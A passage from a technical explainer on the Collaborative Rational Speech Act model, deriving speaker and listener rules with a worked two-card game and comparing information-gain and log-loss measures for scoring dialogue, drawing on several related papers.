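| InfoJigsaw model (Khani and colleagues) | Each player's belief about the other's private meaning | Yes | Private meanings double with each added object, and each step of lookahead multiplies the work by the number of possible actions |

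The entries that grow exponentially are the serious ones. If an assistant could choose among ten messages at each step, an exhaustive search over seven steps would cover ten million sequences. In InfoJigsaw, six objects give each player 64 possible private meanings, and 20 objects would give about a million.

Of these designs, only the InfoJigsaw model gives both partners private information and an explicit belief about the other's. Estienne and colleagues' Collaborative Rational Speech Act (CRSA) model addresses the same situation, but it has no lookahead and represents the target separately. The computation it needs at each turn grows with the product of the numbers of private meanings for each partner, possible targets and possible utterances. A six-card version of Khani and colleagues' game requires 64 × 64 × 7 × 6, or 172,032, combinations in each round of the recursion. Ordinary RSA,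 with one player's 64 private meanings and the same six utterances, requires 384.

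## How does Collaborative Rational Speech Act compute each partner's beliefs?

In the Collaborative Rational Speech Act (CRSA) model, as in the InfoJigsaw model, two partners start with the same table of probabilities and use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs about each other. Estienne and colleagues go further by deriving the rule for speaking, the rule for listening and the belief about the partner from a single quantity that the partners maximize.

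Partner A has a private meaning $m_A$, partner B has a private meaning $m_B$, and the target $y$ is a third variable. Both partners know the joint prior $P(m_A, m_B, y)$, a table that gives a probability to every combination of the three and stays fixed throughout the conversation. The partners take turns speaking, and the same formulas apply when they swap the roles of speaker and listener.

A game with two cards is small enough to work out by hand, though Estienne and colleagues use six cards in their experiments. Each card has a letter, A or B, and a number, 1 or 2. Player A sees only the letters, player B sees only the numbers, and both want to find the card marked A1. The target is "position 1", "position 2" or "no such card". On each turn a player can say only "position 1" or "position 2", meaning that the A1 card may be there. There are four possible letter hands and four possible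 number hands, so there are 16 possible deals. The rules allow at most one A1 card, which excludes the deal of AA with 11. The other 15 deals are equally likely.

Suppose A holds AB and B holds 12, so that the first card is the A1. A speaks first and says "position 1".

### One turn with two private meanings

Estienne and colleagues first build a one-turn version, which they call YRSA. Its gain function is

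$$\mathcal{G} = H_S(U \mid M_A) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log L(y \mid u, m_B) - C(u)\big]$$

The CRSA objective has the same two parts as the RSA objective, with two changes. B takes his own hand into account when interpreting the utterance, and his score is the log probability he assigns to the true target, averaged over all deals and utterances. Working out A's hand does not in itself raise his score.

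To find the best speaker for a given listener, write the gain out in full:

$$\mathcal{G} = -\sum_{m_A,u} P(m_A)\,S(u \mid m_A)\log S(u \mid m_A) + \alpha\!\!\sum_{m_A,m_B,y,u}\!\! P(m_A,m_B,y)\,S(u \mid m_A)\big[\log L(y \mid u,m_B) - C(u)\big]$$

Then differentiate with respect to $S(u \mid m_A)$ and set the result to zero. A multiplier $\lambda(m_A)$ keeps the probabilities for each hand adding up to 1:

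$$-P(m_A)\big[\log S(u \mid m_A) + 1\big] + \alpha\sum_{m_B,y}P(m_A,m_B,y)\big[\log L(y \mid u,m_B) - C(u)\big] - \lambda(m_A) = 0$$

Dividing by $P(m_A)$ turns the joint prior into $P(m_B,y \mid m_A)$, which is what A believes once she has seen her own cards. The terms that don't depend on $u$ disappear in the rescaling, which leaves

$$S(u \mid m_A) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{m_B,y}P(m_B,y \mid m_A)\big[\log L(y \mid u,m_B) - C(u)\big]\Big)$$

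For the listener, only the logarithm contains $L$. Its derivative is $\alpha\sum_{m_A}P(m_A,m_B,y)\,S(u \mid m_A)\,/\,L(y \mid u,m_B)$, which must take the same value for every $y$, so

$$L(y \mid u,m_B) \propto \sum_{m_A}P(m_A,m_B,y)\,S(u \mid m_A)$$

A therefore averages over the hands B might have, and B sums over the hands A might have. Each formula gives a true maximum while the other partner stays fixed, but alternating between the two formulas can end at a local optimum, as in the proof by Zaslavsky and colleagues.

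The appendix in which Estienne and colleagues derive these rules has a sign error in its first line, which puts the listener's term inside the brackets that carry the entropy's minus sign. As written, the gain would fall as the listener did better, and the best speaker would choose the most misleading words. The next line and the main text have the right sign, so the error doesn't affect the model.

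### The first turn by hand

The recursion starts from a literal listener. In the lexicon, "position 1" fits a letter hand with an A in first place. A player with no A must still say something, so she may name either position. "Position 1" therefore fits AA, AB and BB. If player B holds 12, the A1 card is at position 1 when player A holds AA or AB, and there is no A1 card when she holds BB. The literal listener therefore gives position 1 a probability of 2/3.

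The next step is to calculate A's speaking rule for every hand she might hold, including those she doesn't. If she holds AB, she never says "position 2", because B might hold 11. "Position 2" would then fit only BA and BB, so a literal B would give the true answer a probability of zero, and that one case makes the whole average minus infinity. If she holds AA or BB, the two utterances are symmetric, so she says each half the time.

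| A's hand | Target, if B holds 12 | Probability that A says "position 1" | Literal listener's belief | B's belief after one speaker update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | position 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| AB | position 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| BA | no A1 card | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | no A1 card | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from multiplying B's prior of 0.25 for each hand by the middle column. The products are 0.125, 0.25, 0 and 0.125. They add up to 0.5, so doubling them gives beliefs that sum to 1. Position 1 gets 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 2/3 for the literal listener. Neither alpha nor further rounds of the recursion change these figures.

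A cannot see B's hand, but she can work out what he would conclude from each possible hand. With 11 he would give position 1 a probability of 2/3, and with 12 he would give it 0.75. With 21 he would give "no such card" 0.75, and with 22 he would know that there is none. She estimates B's beliefs by weighting these four conclusions by how likely she thinks each hand is.

An ordinary RSA speaker never says anything false, and Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that zeros in the lexicon stay zero through every round of the recursion. A CRSA speaker can say something false, because the lexicon constrains her only through the listener's guess about the target, and a false statement can still lead him to the right guess. In this game, A is truthful only because B might hold 11. If the dealer never gave B that hand, then after one speaker update with alpha at 2.5, the value used in the experiments,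 A would falsely say "position 2" 24 per cent of the time when holding AB.

### Adding the conversation so far

For turn $t$, write $w_t$ for the transcript of everything said before it, $m_S$ for the current speaker's private meaning and $m_L$ for the current listener's. The CRSA gain is

$$\mathcal{G}_t = H(U_t \mid M_S, W_t) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log L_t(y \mid u_t, w_t, m_L) - C(u_t)\big]$$

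The average now runs over possible transcripts as well. Each transcript contributes separate terms, so the partners need to consider only the transcript of their actual conversation. The derivation is then the same as before, except that every $P(m_S,m_L,y)$ is multiplied by $P(w_t \mid m_S,m_L)$, the probability that two people with these private meanings would have produced that transcript.

That probability splits in two, because each person's past utterances depended only on her own private meaning and on what both had already heard:

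$$P(w_t \mid m_S,m_L) = \underbrace{\prod_{i<t:\ \text{current speaker spoke}} S_i(u_i \mid w_i, m_S)}_{\beta_L(m_S)}\;\;\underbrace{\prod_{i<t:\ \text{current listener spoke}} S_i(u_i \mid w_i, m_L)}_{\beta_S(m_L)}$$

The speaker uses $\beta_S(m_L)$ to judge the listener's private meaning, and the listener uses $\beta_L(m_S)$ to judge the speaker's. Estienne and colleagues call these products beliefs, but a product of this kind is not yet a probability distribution. After A's first utterance, the values for her four hands are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 2. To get a partner belief, the speaker combines the product with the prior and rescales:

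$$b_S(m_L \mid m_S) = \frac{\beta_S(m_L)\,P(m_L \mid m_S)}{\sum_{m'_L}\beta_S(m'_L)\,P(m'_L \mid m_S)}$$

The two update rules are then

$$S_t(u \mid w_t,m_S) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{m_L} b_S(m_L \mid m_S)\sum_y P(y \mid m_S,m_L)\big[\log L_t(y \mid u,w_t,m_L) - C(u)\big]\Big)$$

$$L_t(y \mid u,w_t,m_L) \propto \sum_{m_S}\beta_L(m_S)\,P(m_S,m_L,y)\,S_t(u \mid w_t,m_S)$$

Each partner's own past utterances cancel out of her own rule, since she already knows what she holds. (The last line of the appendix prints $\beta_S$ where $\beta_L$ belongs in the listener's rule. The main text is correct.)

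Both products depend only on the transcript and the shared rules, so either partner can compute them, and they work as a kind of common ground. The partners reach different conclusions because each combines these products with their own hand. After A says "position 1", B assigns a probability of 1/2 to A having AB if B has 12. If B has 11, B knows that A can't have AA, and the probability of AB is 2/3.

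When Estienne and colleagues start the recursion from a lexicon, the literal listener at each turn uses the plain prior without $\beta_L$. So in the first round, the speaker chooses words for an imagined listener who ignores earlier turns, although her own belief about that listener's hand is up to date. The next listener update includes the conversation history.

### The second and third turns

B now speaks. His belief about A's hand, shown in the last column of the table above, changes what he would say with some of his hands. When he holds 11, for example, he believes that A has AB with probability 2/3 and BB with probability 1/3. If she has BB, she already knows that there is no A1 card. If she has AB, the card is at position 1, and a literal A would give that answer with probability 2/3 after hearing "position 1" and 1/3 after hearing "position 2". B is therefore more likely to say "position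 1" by a factor of $2^{2\alpha/3}$, which is 3.17 when alpha is 2.5, so he says it 76 per cent of the time. If he did not remember A's first utterance, he would say each with probability 1/2.

| B's hand | Says "position 1", history ignored | Says "position 1", history used | A's belief, history ignored | A's belief, history used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
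| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The "history used" columns are for an alpha of 2.5 and one speaker update. When B, who holds 12, says "position 1", A adds up the probabilities of the hands with a 1 in first place. She gives position 1 a probability of 0.86, compared with 0.75 when she ignores the history. B hadn't spoken before, so the whole gain comes from A knowing that he chose his words with her probable hand in mind.

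A second round of the recursion raises A's probability to 0.97, and further rounds bring it closer to 1, while the version that ignores the history stays at 0.75.

At the third turn A says "position 1" again, and B multiplies the first-turn factor for each hand by the probability that A would repeat herself if she held it. With one update per turn, that probability is 0.79 for AA, 1 for AB and 0.30 for BB. The products are 0.40, 1 and 0.15, and BA stays at 0. After rescaling, B believes AA at 0.26, AB at 0.65 and BB at 0.10, and B's belief in position 1 has risen from 0.75 to 0.90.

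### When the belief makes no difference

If $\beta_S(m_L)$ has the same value for every private meaning $m_L$, it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula for $b_S$, and the speaker's weights return to $P(m_L,y \mid m_S)$, their values before anybody spoke. If $\beta_L$ is constant too, the listener's rule also returns to its one-turn form. CRSA then reduces to RSA run separately at each turn, and the transcript can affect the result only through the lexicon or the language model's prompt.

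This always happens at the first turn, when both products are empty, and whenever the words would have been equally likely whatever the partner knew, as with a greeting. A language model can produce the same effect if its probabilities depend too little on the private meaning in its prompt. If it gives a patient's sentence a probability of 0.011 under one set of symptoms and 0.010 under another, the sentence shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1. Ten such sentences shift them by a factor of 2.6 if they all point the same way. So if an experiment finds no difference between CRSA and turn-by-turn RSA, the reason may only be that the language model's probabilities barely varied with the private meaning.

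The main fault of turn-by-turn RSA is that it leaves out the belief $\beta$, which changes which speaker is best, as the second turn of the card game shows. Estienne and colleagues' objection that it treats past utterances as still open to choice is less important. By the chain rule, the joint entropy of the past and new utterances is $H(W_t \mid M) + H(U_t \mid M, W_t)$, and the first term is constant once the past is fixed, so it can't affect which speaker is best.

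### Testing the assumptions

Both partners must know the true joint prior. In the card game, they can calculate it by counting deals. If four in five letters are A but partner B assumes an even split, his beliefs will be wrong. Holding 12, he gives position 1 a probability of 0.75 after partner A's first utterance, when the correct value is 0.96. For a medical consultation, someone has to supply a table of how likely each combination of symptoms, medical knowledge and diseases is. Estienne and colleagues say that one of the model's major limitations is the lack of a systematic way to define the private meanings. They suggest representing each meaning as a list of continuous numbers from a language model, which would turn the sums into integrals and make the joint prior harder to specify.

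CRSA also requires the private meanings to stay fixed. If a patient has no fever at the second turn and develops one by the sixth, CRSA multiplies both reports as evidence about one unchanging set of symptoms. A program could allow for change by spreading some probability between neighbouring states before each update. Estienne and colleagues mention changing meanings and conversations among more than two people as possible extensions.

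A third requirement is a short list of utterances, fixed in advance. Adding an utterance to the list can change a listener's beliefs even if nobody says it. Suppose A could also say "I have no A", which fits only BB. With alpha at 2.5, a player with BB would then say "position 1" only 17 per cent of the time, because the new sentence is more informative. When B hears "position 1" from A, his probability for that position is now 0.90 instead of 0.75, although her words and both hands are unchanged. For open-ended text, Estienne and colleagues propose applying the rules to one token at a time, and they expect this may change how well the model reasons.

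The gain also covers only one turn at a time. When a doctor asks "Do you have a fever?", the gain includes only what the question reveals about the doctor's own knowledge. The patient's answer counts toward the next turn's gain, so the equations provide no incentive to ask a question for its answer.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Each partner assumes the other chooses utterances using the same equations, lexicon, alpha and number of rounds of reasoning. Suppose B is instead a literal speaker, who picks at random among the utterances that fit his hand without reasoning about A. When he says "position 1" at the second turn, A should give that position a probability of 0.75. She gives it 0.86 after one round of reasoning and 0.97 after two, so more reasoning makes her more overconfident.

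### A slip of the tongue

A single mistake can make a player permanently rule out the partner's true hand. In a new deal, A holds BA and B holds 11, so the A1 card is at position 2. A misreads her hand and says "position 1". Under the equations, a player with BA never says this, so B now assigns probability 0 to BA, 2/3 to AB and 1/3 to BB. B replies "position 1".

A notices her mistake and says "position 2". A player with AB would never say that, so B's probability for AB also falls to 0. The true hand gets a factor of 1 this time, but its probability was already 0, so it stays at 0. Only BB is left, and B, who was uncertain before the correction, is now wrongly certain that there is no A1 card. He will not change his mind however many times A repeats "position 2".

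Khani and colleagues avoided exact zeros in their model by adding 0.01 to the probability of every action and rescaling. Here, the same step gives the true hand a probability of 0.7 per cent after the slip and 2.7 per cent after the correction, when B still gives "no such card" 95 per cent. B recovers slowly because a player with no A could easily have said "position 2" too. A language model used as the starting speaker also avoids exact zeros because it gives every sentence some probability, but multiplying by a very small probability at an early turn can take a long conversation to undo.

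A better remedy is to let the listener consider that the partner may be unreliable. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives each agent a belief about the partner's fidelity, meaning how likely the partner is to express messages in their standard form, and a separate belief about the partner's knowledge. An agent who doubts a partner's fidelity relies less on that partner's words when listening and puts more effort into its own when speaking. By contrast, Khani and colleagues' 0.01 is the same for every partner and never changes with experience. People seem to differ enough to make modelling each partner's reliability worthwhile. Mayn's dissertation combines experiments with RSA modelling to study why some people reason about speakers more than others do, and how listeners adjust their interpretations to a speaker's competence.

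### The cost of the calculation

Remembering the conversation is cheap. The two-card game needs eight stored numbers, one for each hand, however long it lasts.

The speaking and listening rules take the most computation. A must work out what she would say with every possible hand, including the ones she can see she doesn't have, because B will interpret her words by comparing those hands. For each hand, she must consider every hand B could have, every target and every utterance, so the amount of computation in a round is the product of the numbers of A's hands, B's hands, targets and utterances.

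Two cards need 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 steps per round, and ten cards need about 115 million.

A program can skip the combinations with zero prior probability. With six cards, only 2,187 of the 28,672 combinations of hands and target are possible, since the two hands together determine where the A1 card is. But each extra card more than triples the number of possible combinations.

Using a language model as the starting speaker adds computation, because the model has to score the candidate sentences. Estienne and colleagues computed these scores in advance for their medical dialogues. If a patient could have any combination of 20 symptoms, there would be over a million private meanings, and the language model would have to score each candidate sentence under all of them.

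## How do conditional entropy and information gain score a listener?

At every turn, a CRSA listener gives each possible target a probability. An evaluator who knows the true target can check how much probability it got, and whether the latest words raised or lowered it. Information gain averages these changes into a score in bits. If $Y$ is the target, $M_L$ the listener's private meaning, $U_t$ the latest utterance and $W_t$ everything said before it, then

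$$\mathrm{IG}_t = H(Y \mid M_L) - H(Y \mid U_t, W_t, M_L)$$

Information gain is the average uncertainty of a listener who knows only her own private meaning, minus her average uncertainty after she hears the dialogue.

For a single round, the gain is $\log_2 L(y) - \log_2 P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the probability of the true target before the dialogue and $L(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The gain is 1 bit if the listener doubles the true target's probability and −1 bit if the listener halves it.

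### The two-card game in bits

Suppose again that B holds 12 and that A, who holds AB, says "position 1". B starts with two equally likely answers, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The literal listener's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits, and the pragmatic listener's rises to 3/4, a gain of 0.585 bits.

If A holds BB, there is no A1 card, but half the time she says "position 1" anyway. The literal listener's probability for the truth then falls to 1/3, a loss of 0.585 bits, and the pragmatic listener's falls to 1/4, a loss of 1 bit. The pragmatic listener still drew the best conclusion available from her words, but in this round it happened to be wrong.

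The average over everything A might hold and say, given B's 12, shows whether the conclusion was worth drawing:

| A's hand and words | Chance | True target | Literal listener's gain | Pragmatic listener's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA, "position 1" | 1/8 | position 1 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| AA, "position 2" | 1/8 | position 1 | −0.585 | −1 |
| AB, "position 1" | 1/4 | position 1 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
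| BA, "position 2" | 1/4 | no A1 card | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| BB, "position 1" | 1/8 | no A1 card | −0.585 | −1 |
| BB, "position 2" | 1/8 | no A1 card | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| Average | | | 0.165 | 0.189 |

The pragmatic listener loses more in the bad rounds but still does better overall. If B instead holds 11, he starts with 1.585 bits of uncertainty and gains 0.667 on average. If he holds 22, he already knows there is no A1 card and has nothing to learn. Over all 15 deals, the pragmatic listener starts with 0.850 bits of uncertainty and gains 0.234.

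### Log loss and entropy

To measure the gain in their experiments, Estienne and colleagues play $N$ rounds, take the probability that the listener gave the true target in each, and average the negative logarithms:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log L_t\big(y^{(i)} \mid u_t^{(i)}, w_t^{(i)}, m_L^{(i)}\big)$$

They call this the listener's conditional entropy, but it is log loss. Conditional entropy depends only on how well the dialogue predicts the target. Log loss also depends on whether the listener draws the right conclusions from the dialogue. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026) states the relation between them:

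$$\text{expected log loss} = H(Y \mid U_t, W_t, M_L) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, L_t)\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits in a listener's log loss when it believes $L_t$ but the correct probabilities are $P$. It is zero if $L_t$ and $P$ are the same and positive otherwise. In the two-card game with B holding 12, the conditional entropy after A speaks is 0.811 bits, which is also the pragmatic listener's log loss. The literal listener's log loss is 0.835 bits because it gives the likelier target a probability of 2/3 instead of the correct 3/4.

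A true average information gain can't be negative, because it is the mutual information between the dialogue and the target, given what the listener already knew. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) gives the standard result that mutual information is zero when two variables are independent and positive otherwise. A single observation can still raise uncertainty. For example, a doctor who is 95 per cent sure that a patient has a cold has 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If the patient then mentions a rash that makes measles equally likely, the doctor's uncertainty correctly rises to 1 bit.

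A gain calculated from log loss can be negative. If the listener misreads the dialogue badly enough, the divergence exceeds the information the dialogue provides, and the listener would have scored better by ignoring the dialogue.

Some related measures cannot produce negative gains, by definition. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the information in a message as the improvement it allows the best predictor in some family, and requires that the family include predictors that ignore the message. A misleading message therefore scores zero. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that researchers estimate this quantity by training or fine-tuning two models, one with the message and one without. Estienne and colleagues instead score one fixed listener that has no chance to learn that the words are misleading, so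 gains can be negative. This is the better choice for testing a listener, because the test should be able to show when the listener misunderstands.

The gain can also be negative by chance. With B holding 12, even the perfect listener loses one bit in a quarter of rounds, and over ten rounds his average gain is negative about 22 per cent of the time. Over the 500 rounds that Estienne and colleagues use, his average gain would almost never be negative.

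A mathematical result favors the logarithm over other penalties. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) measures the benefit of extra information by how much it improves the best possible prediction. The paper proves that if the target has more than two possible values and this benefit is to behave sensibly when the data are processed, the penalty must be log loss and the benefit must be mutual information. For targets with two values, other penalties also qualify.

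### What log loss adds to accuracy

Accuracy counts how often the listener's favourite answer is right. In the two-card game the literal and pragmatic listeners have the same favourites, so with B holding 12 both are right 75 per cent of the time. Estienne and colleagues report information gain beside accuracy because accuracy leaves out the listener's confidence. The table below shows how much confidence matters when B is right 75 per cent of the time whatever he believes:

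| Probability B gives his favourite answer | Accuracy | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 75% | 0.165 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.189 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | 75% | −0.136 |
| 0.99 | 75% | −0.672 |

The gain is highest when B's confidence equals his accuracy. Above about 0.92 it is negative, although his guesses are as good as ever.

A listener who is certain and wrong has an infinite log loss, and a single such round makes the average loss infinite. B's loss would be infinite after A's slip of the tongue, because he rules out her true hand for good. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the minimum they choose affects the score. With a minimum of 0.0001, each such round adds 13.3 bits of loss, which lowers the average information gain over 500 rounds by 0.027 bits.

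Overconfidence of this kind is common in language models, or at least it was in 2024 models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models one clue per turn about a secret city and asked for a guess and a confidence level each time. Llama 3.1 8B was right 14.5 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 75 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B was right 18.6 per cent of the time, with a gap of 66 points. The gap depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. When they sampled repeated answers from the 8B model and counted how many agreed, the gap fell from 75 points to 38. A language model's log loss therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get probabilities from it.

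A listener can also learn a great deal and still be wrong. If the dialogue raises the probability of the true answer from 1 to 30 per cent while a false answer has 40 per cent, the listener gains 4.9 bits but gives the false answer. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains language models to read evidence over several turns, found the same pattern in 3,972 recorded runs. Runs that ended with a wrong answer still had an average total gain of 2.10, compared with 4.06 for runs that ended with a correct one. The paper acknowledges that easier questions may explain part of the difference.

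### How alpha changes the score

A listener's score depends on the alpha he assumes the speaker has. In the game with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square, suppose a speaker whose alpha is 1 says "blue". A listener who assumes the right alpha has a log loss of 0.97 bits, against 1 bit for a literal listener, who doesn't reason about the speaker. A listener who assumes an alpha of 4 is too sure that she means the blue square, and his log loss is 1.4 bits. Even assuming an alpha of 2 gives a slightly higher loss than the literal listener's.

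Extra rounds of reasoning carry the same risk. At the second turn of the two-card game, when B says "position 1" and alpha is 2.5, one round of reasoning gains A about 0.41 bits on average if B reasons the way she thinks he does, but only 0.13 if he picks at random among the words that fit his hand. With two rounds, she gains 0.8 bits on average if she is right about B and loses roughly 0.3 if she is wrong.

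For any given speaker, the CRSA listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker's habits, so no other listener can have a lower expected log loss on that speaker's dialogues. When the same program plays both speaker and listener, CRSA's score measures how much the two can communicate if each is right about the other.

Estienne and colleagues found that all their iterated models produced uniform distributions when alpha was 1 or below. Zaslavsky and colleagues derive a random speaker for alphas below 1, which would explain this result if the lexicon had no zeros. But the card game's lexicon has zeros, and B's first-turn gain is 0.189 bits at every alpha above 0, so it is hard to see why the distributions would be uniform in that game.

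### Whose probabilities?

Estienne and colleagues use the probabilities of the listener they are testing. Other researchers put different probabilities into the same formula, so their scores mean different things.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, use an ideal listener to score messages. Each member of a team sees part of a table that rates four options on five attributes, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. A separate program counts the complete tables that fit what a member has seen and heard. An option's probability is the share of those tables in which it has the highest total. A message earns 2 bits if it raises the correct option's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, and nothing if it only repeats a rating that everybody knows.

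Chen and colleagues had to modify this gain to use it as a training reward. A true statement can lower the probability of the right answer, for instance when the best option has one poor rating and a teammate mentions that rating first. An invented rating can raise it. They therefore reward a statement only if it is correct and the speaker had grounds for it, and they don't penalize honest statements that happen to mislead. With this training, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B raised their combined scores on seven unfamiliar tasks by 32, 25 and 28 points out of 700, compared with 11, 2 and 3 points when training rewarded only the team's final result. The improvement can't all be attributed to the information reward, because the models also earned rewards for using what teammates told them.

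The ideal listener's gain measures how much information is available in a message, but the model receiving it may use less. Two methods for training agents that look things up with tools use the model's own probabilities instead. *A²TGPO* (2026) defines a turn's gain as the change in the probability that the model gives the correct answer. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses the change in log probability. If a turn lowers the log probability, the method returns to the point before that turn and tries alternatives.

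Information gain per turn also tends to shrink as a conversation succeeds, because a turn can't remove more uncertainty than remains. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that in guessing games, models' yes/no questions gained less information as the list of candidates narrowed.

### Learning from a speaker who isn't paying attention

A positive gain shows that the listener learned something about the target, but not that the speaker had a model of the listener. For example, a recorded weather forecast informs people even though the recording has no model of its audience.

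For example, suppose A in the two-card game ignores B and picks at random among the words that fit her hand. On the first turn, she uses each word exactly as often as the CRSA speaker, who considers every hand B might have, so B's information gain is 0.189 bits with either speaker.

On the second turn, after hearing "position 1", A gains an average of 0.19 bits from a B who ignores her, if she knows that he does, and 0.41 bits from a B who takes her probable hand into account. The difference of 0.22 bits is a fair measure of what B's tracking contributed. But measuring this difference required a second speaker who was identical except for the tracking, and such controls are hard to arrange for language models.

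A speaker can also track a listener's beliefs without producing any information gain. When Roger tells Nina "Yeah", he is responding to his estimate of what she has understood. If she had already understood everything, "Yeah" may well have been the right reply even though it didn't change her beliefs about the question.

### Informing and being useful

A speaker may also care more about what the listener does than about what the listener believes. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compare three speakers who differ only in what they try to maximize:

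$$U_{\text{belief}} = \log P_L(w \mid u) \qquad U_{\text{action}} = \log \pi_L(a^* \mid u, A) \qquad U_{\text{combined}} = \sum_{a \in A} \pi_L(a \mid u, A)\,R(a, w)$$

Here $w$ is the true state of the world, $A$ is the set of actions open to the listener, $\pi_L$ is the probability that the listener takes an action, $R$ is the reward for that action and $a^*$ is the best action. The belief-oriented speaker chooses utterances to give the listener true beliefs, like the speaker in ordinary RSA. The action-oriented speaker chooses them to get the listener to take one particular action. The combined speaker chooses them so that whatever action the listener takes earns a high reward.

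In the simulations, the listener chooses one of three objects. Each object's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. For example, green is worth 2, blue is worth −2 and a circle is worth 1. The speaker knows all the values and may send one message about one of them, and the listener always believes the message.

| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Average reward, these three objects | Average reward, any three objects |
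|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The truthful speaker helps the listener least with the choice at hand. She picks true messages at random, because all of them are equally informative about the world, including those about colours that none of the three objects has. The other two speakers talk about what matters for the choice, and they exaggerate. If the best available object is a circle, saying "circles are worth 2" makes the listener more likely to take it, but it also makes the listener certain of a false value, so the log loss on the true value of a circle is infinite.

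The exaggeration does harm later, when the listener applies the same false belief to other objects. When the combined speaker chose her message by considering all nine possible objects, she told the truth more often (53 per cent of the time) and the average reward over any three objects rose to 0.95. A version that always chose the best message was entirely truthful and reached an average reward of 1.28. In these simulations, telling the truth led to higher rewards when the speaker didn't know which decision the listener would have to make.

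An ordinary reference game can't distinguish these motives. Sumers and colleagues show that when one object is worth 100 and the others nothing, the three speakers behave identically, because the listener picks the right object exactly when it holds the right belief. The same is true of the card game, so any of the three speakers could produce a high information gain in it.

Which speaker counts as informative depends on the target the evaluator picks. The action-oriented speaker does badly if the target is the value of each colour and shape, but well if it is the best object in front of the listener. She does well on the second target even though she sends false messages, because her objective is almost the log probability of that target. If a patient asks a doctor which of two drugs to take, an exaggerated warning about one could produce a large gain on "which drug?" and a large loss on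 "how dangerous is it?"

### A score computed from the text alone

All of these measures require a known target and someone's probabilities for it, and most real conversations have neither. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) proposes a score that requires only the transcript, for conversations in which a user is looking for information.

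Their program splits each answer into sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector $z$, a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Each sentence has a weight $w$, which is its cosine similarity to the user's question (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), with anything below 0.05 set to zero. The program represents what is still uncertain as a bell-shaped distribution over the vector space, and stores its precision matrix $J$. High precision in a direction means little uncertainty there. After each answer it updates the matrix and computes a gain:

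$$J_t = J_{t-1} + \sum_i \frac{w_{t,i}}{\sigma^2}\, z_{t,i} z_{t,i}^{\top} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det J_t}{\det J_{t-1}}$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how much a sentence counts. The total for the conversation is the sum of the gains.

Suppose the precision starts at 1 in every direction, each sentence has $w/\sigma^2$ equal to 1, and every vector has length 1. The first sentence raises the precision in its own direction from 1 to 2 and adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2$, or 0.5 bits. Repeating it raises the precision from 2 to 3 and adds 0.292 bits. If the second sentence instead covered a different aspect of the question, with a vector at right angles to the first, it would add another 0.5 bits. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 to the first sentence would add 0.34 bits, and so would a contradiction with the same similarity, because the formula does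 not account for whether sentences agree.

He and colleagues tested the score on pairs of conversations by predicting that people would prefer the conversation with the higher total. With a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the prediction matched the recorded preference in 84.03 per cent of pairs on MT-Bench, 65.80 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 71.64 per cent on UltraFeedback. The best of six 2025 language models acting as judges reached 81.93, 66.42 and 71.43 per cent. The judges took between 132 and 633 seconds for 100 MT-Bench pairs, while the score took 86 seconds.

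The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. He and colleagues had each judge rate a conversation with a whole number from 1 to 10 and no explanation. They counted a tie as an error, and a score with many decimal places rarely ties. They note that judges might do better if shown both conversations together.

It is also unclear why the score predicts preferences. A baseline that summed only the similarity between each response and the conversation agreed with people in 44.5 per cent of clear-cut MT-Bench pairs, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues conclude that tracking earlier content is essential. But that baseline counts one similarity per turn, regardless of the answer's length, while their score adds something for every relevant sentence. People may prefer answers that contain more relevant material, so a plain count of relevant sentences would be a more informative baseline.

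A padding test by He and colleagues addresses part of this worry. They added text to 100 UltraFeedback answers, up to twice the original length, and measured how much the score rose. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, irrelevant text raised the score by 0.032 (0.5 per cent), repeated text by 0.111 (2.5 per cent) and new relevant text by 5.697 (105 per cent), so the score clearly doesn't measure length alone.

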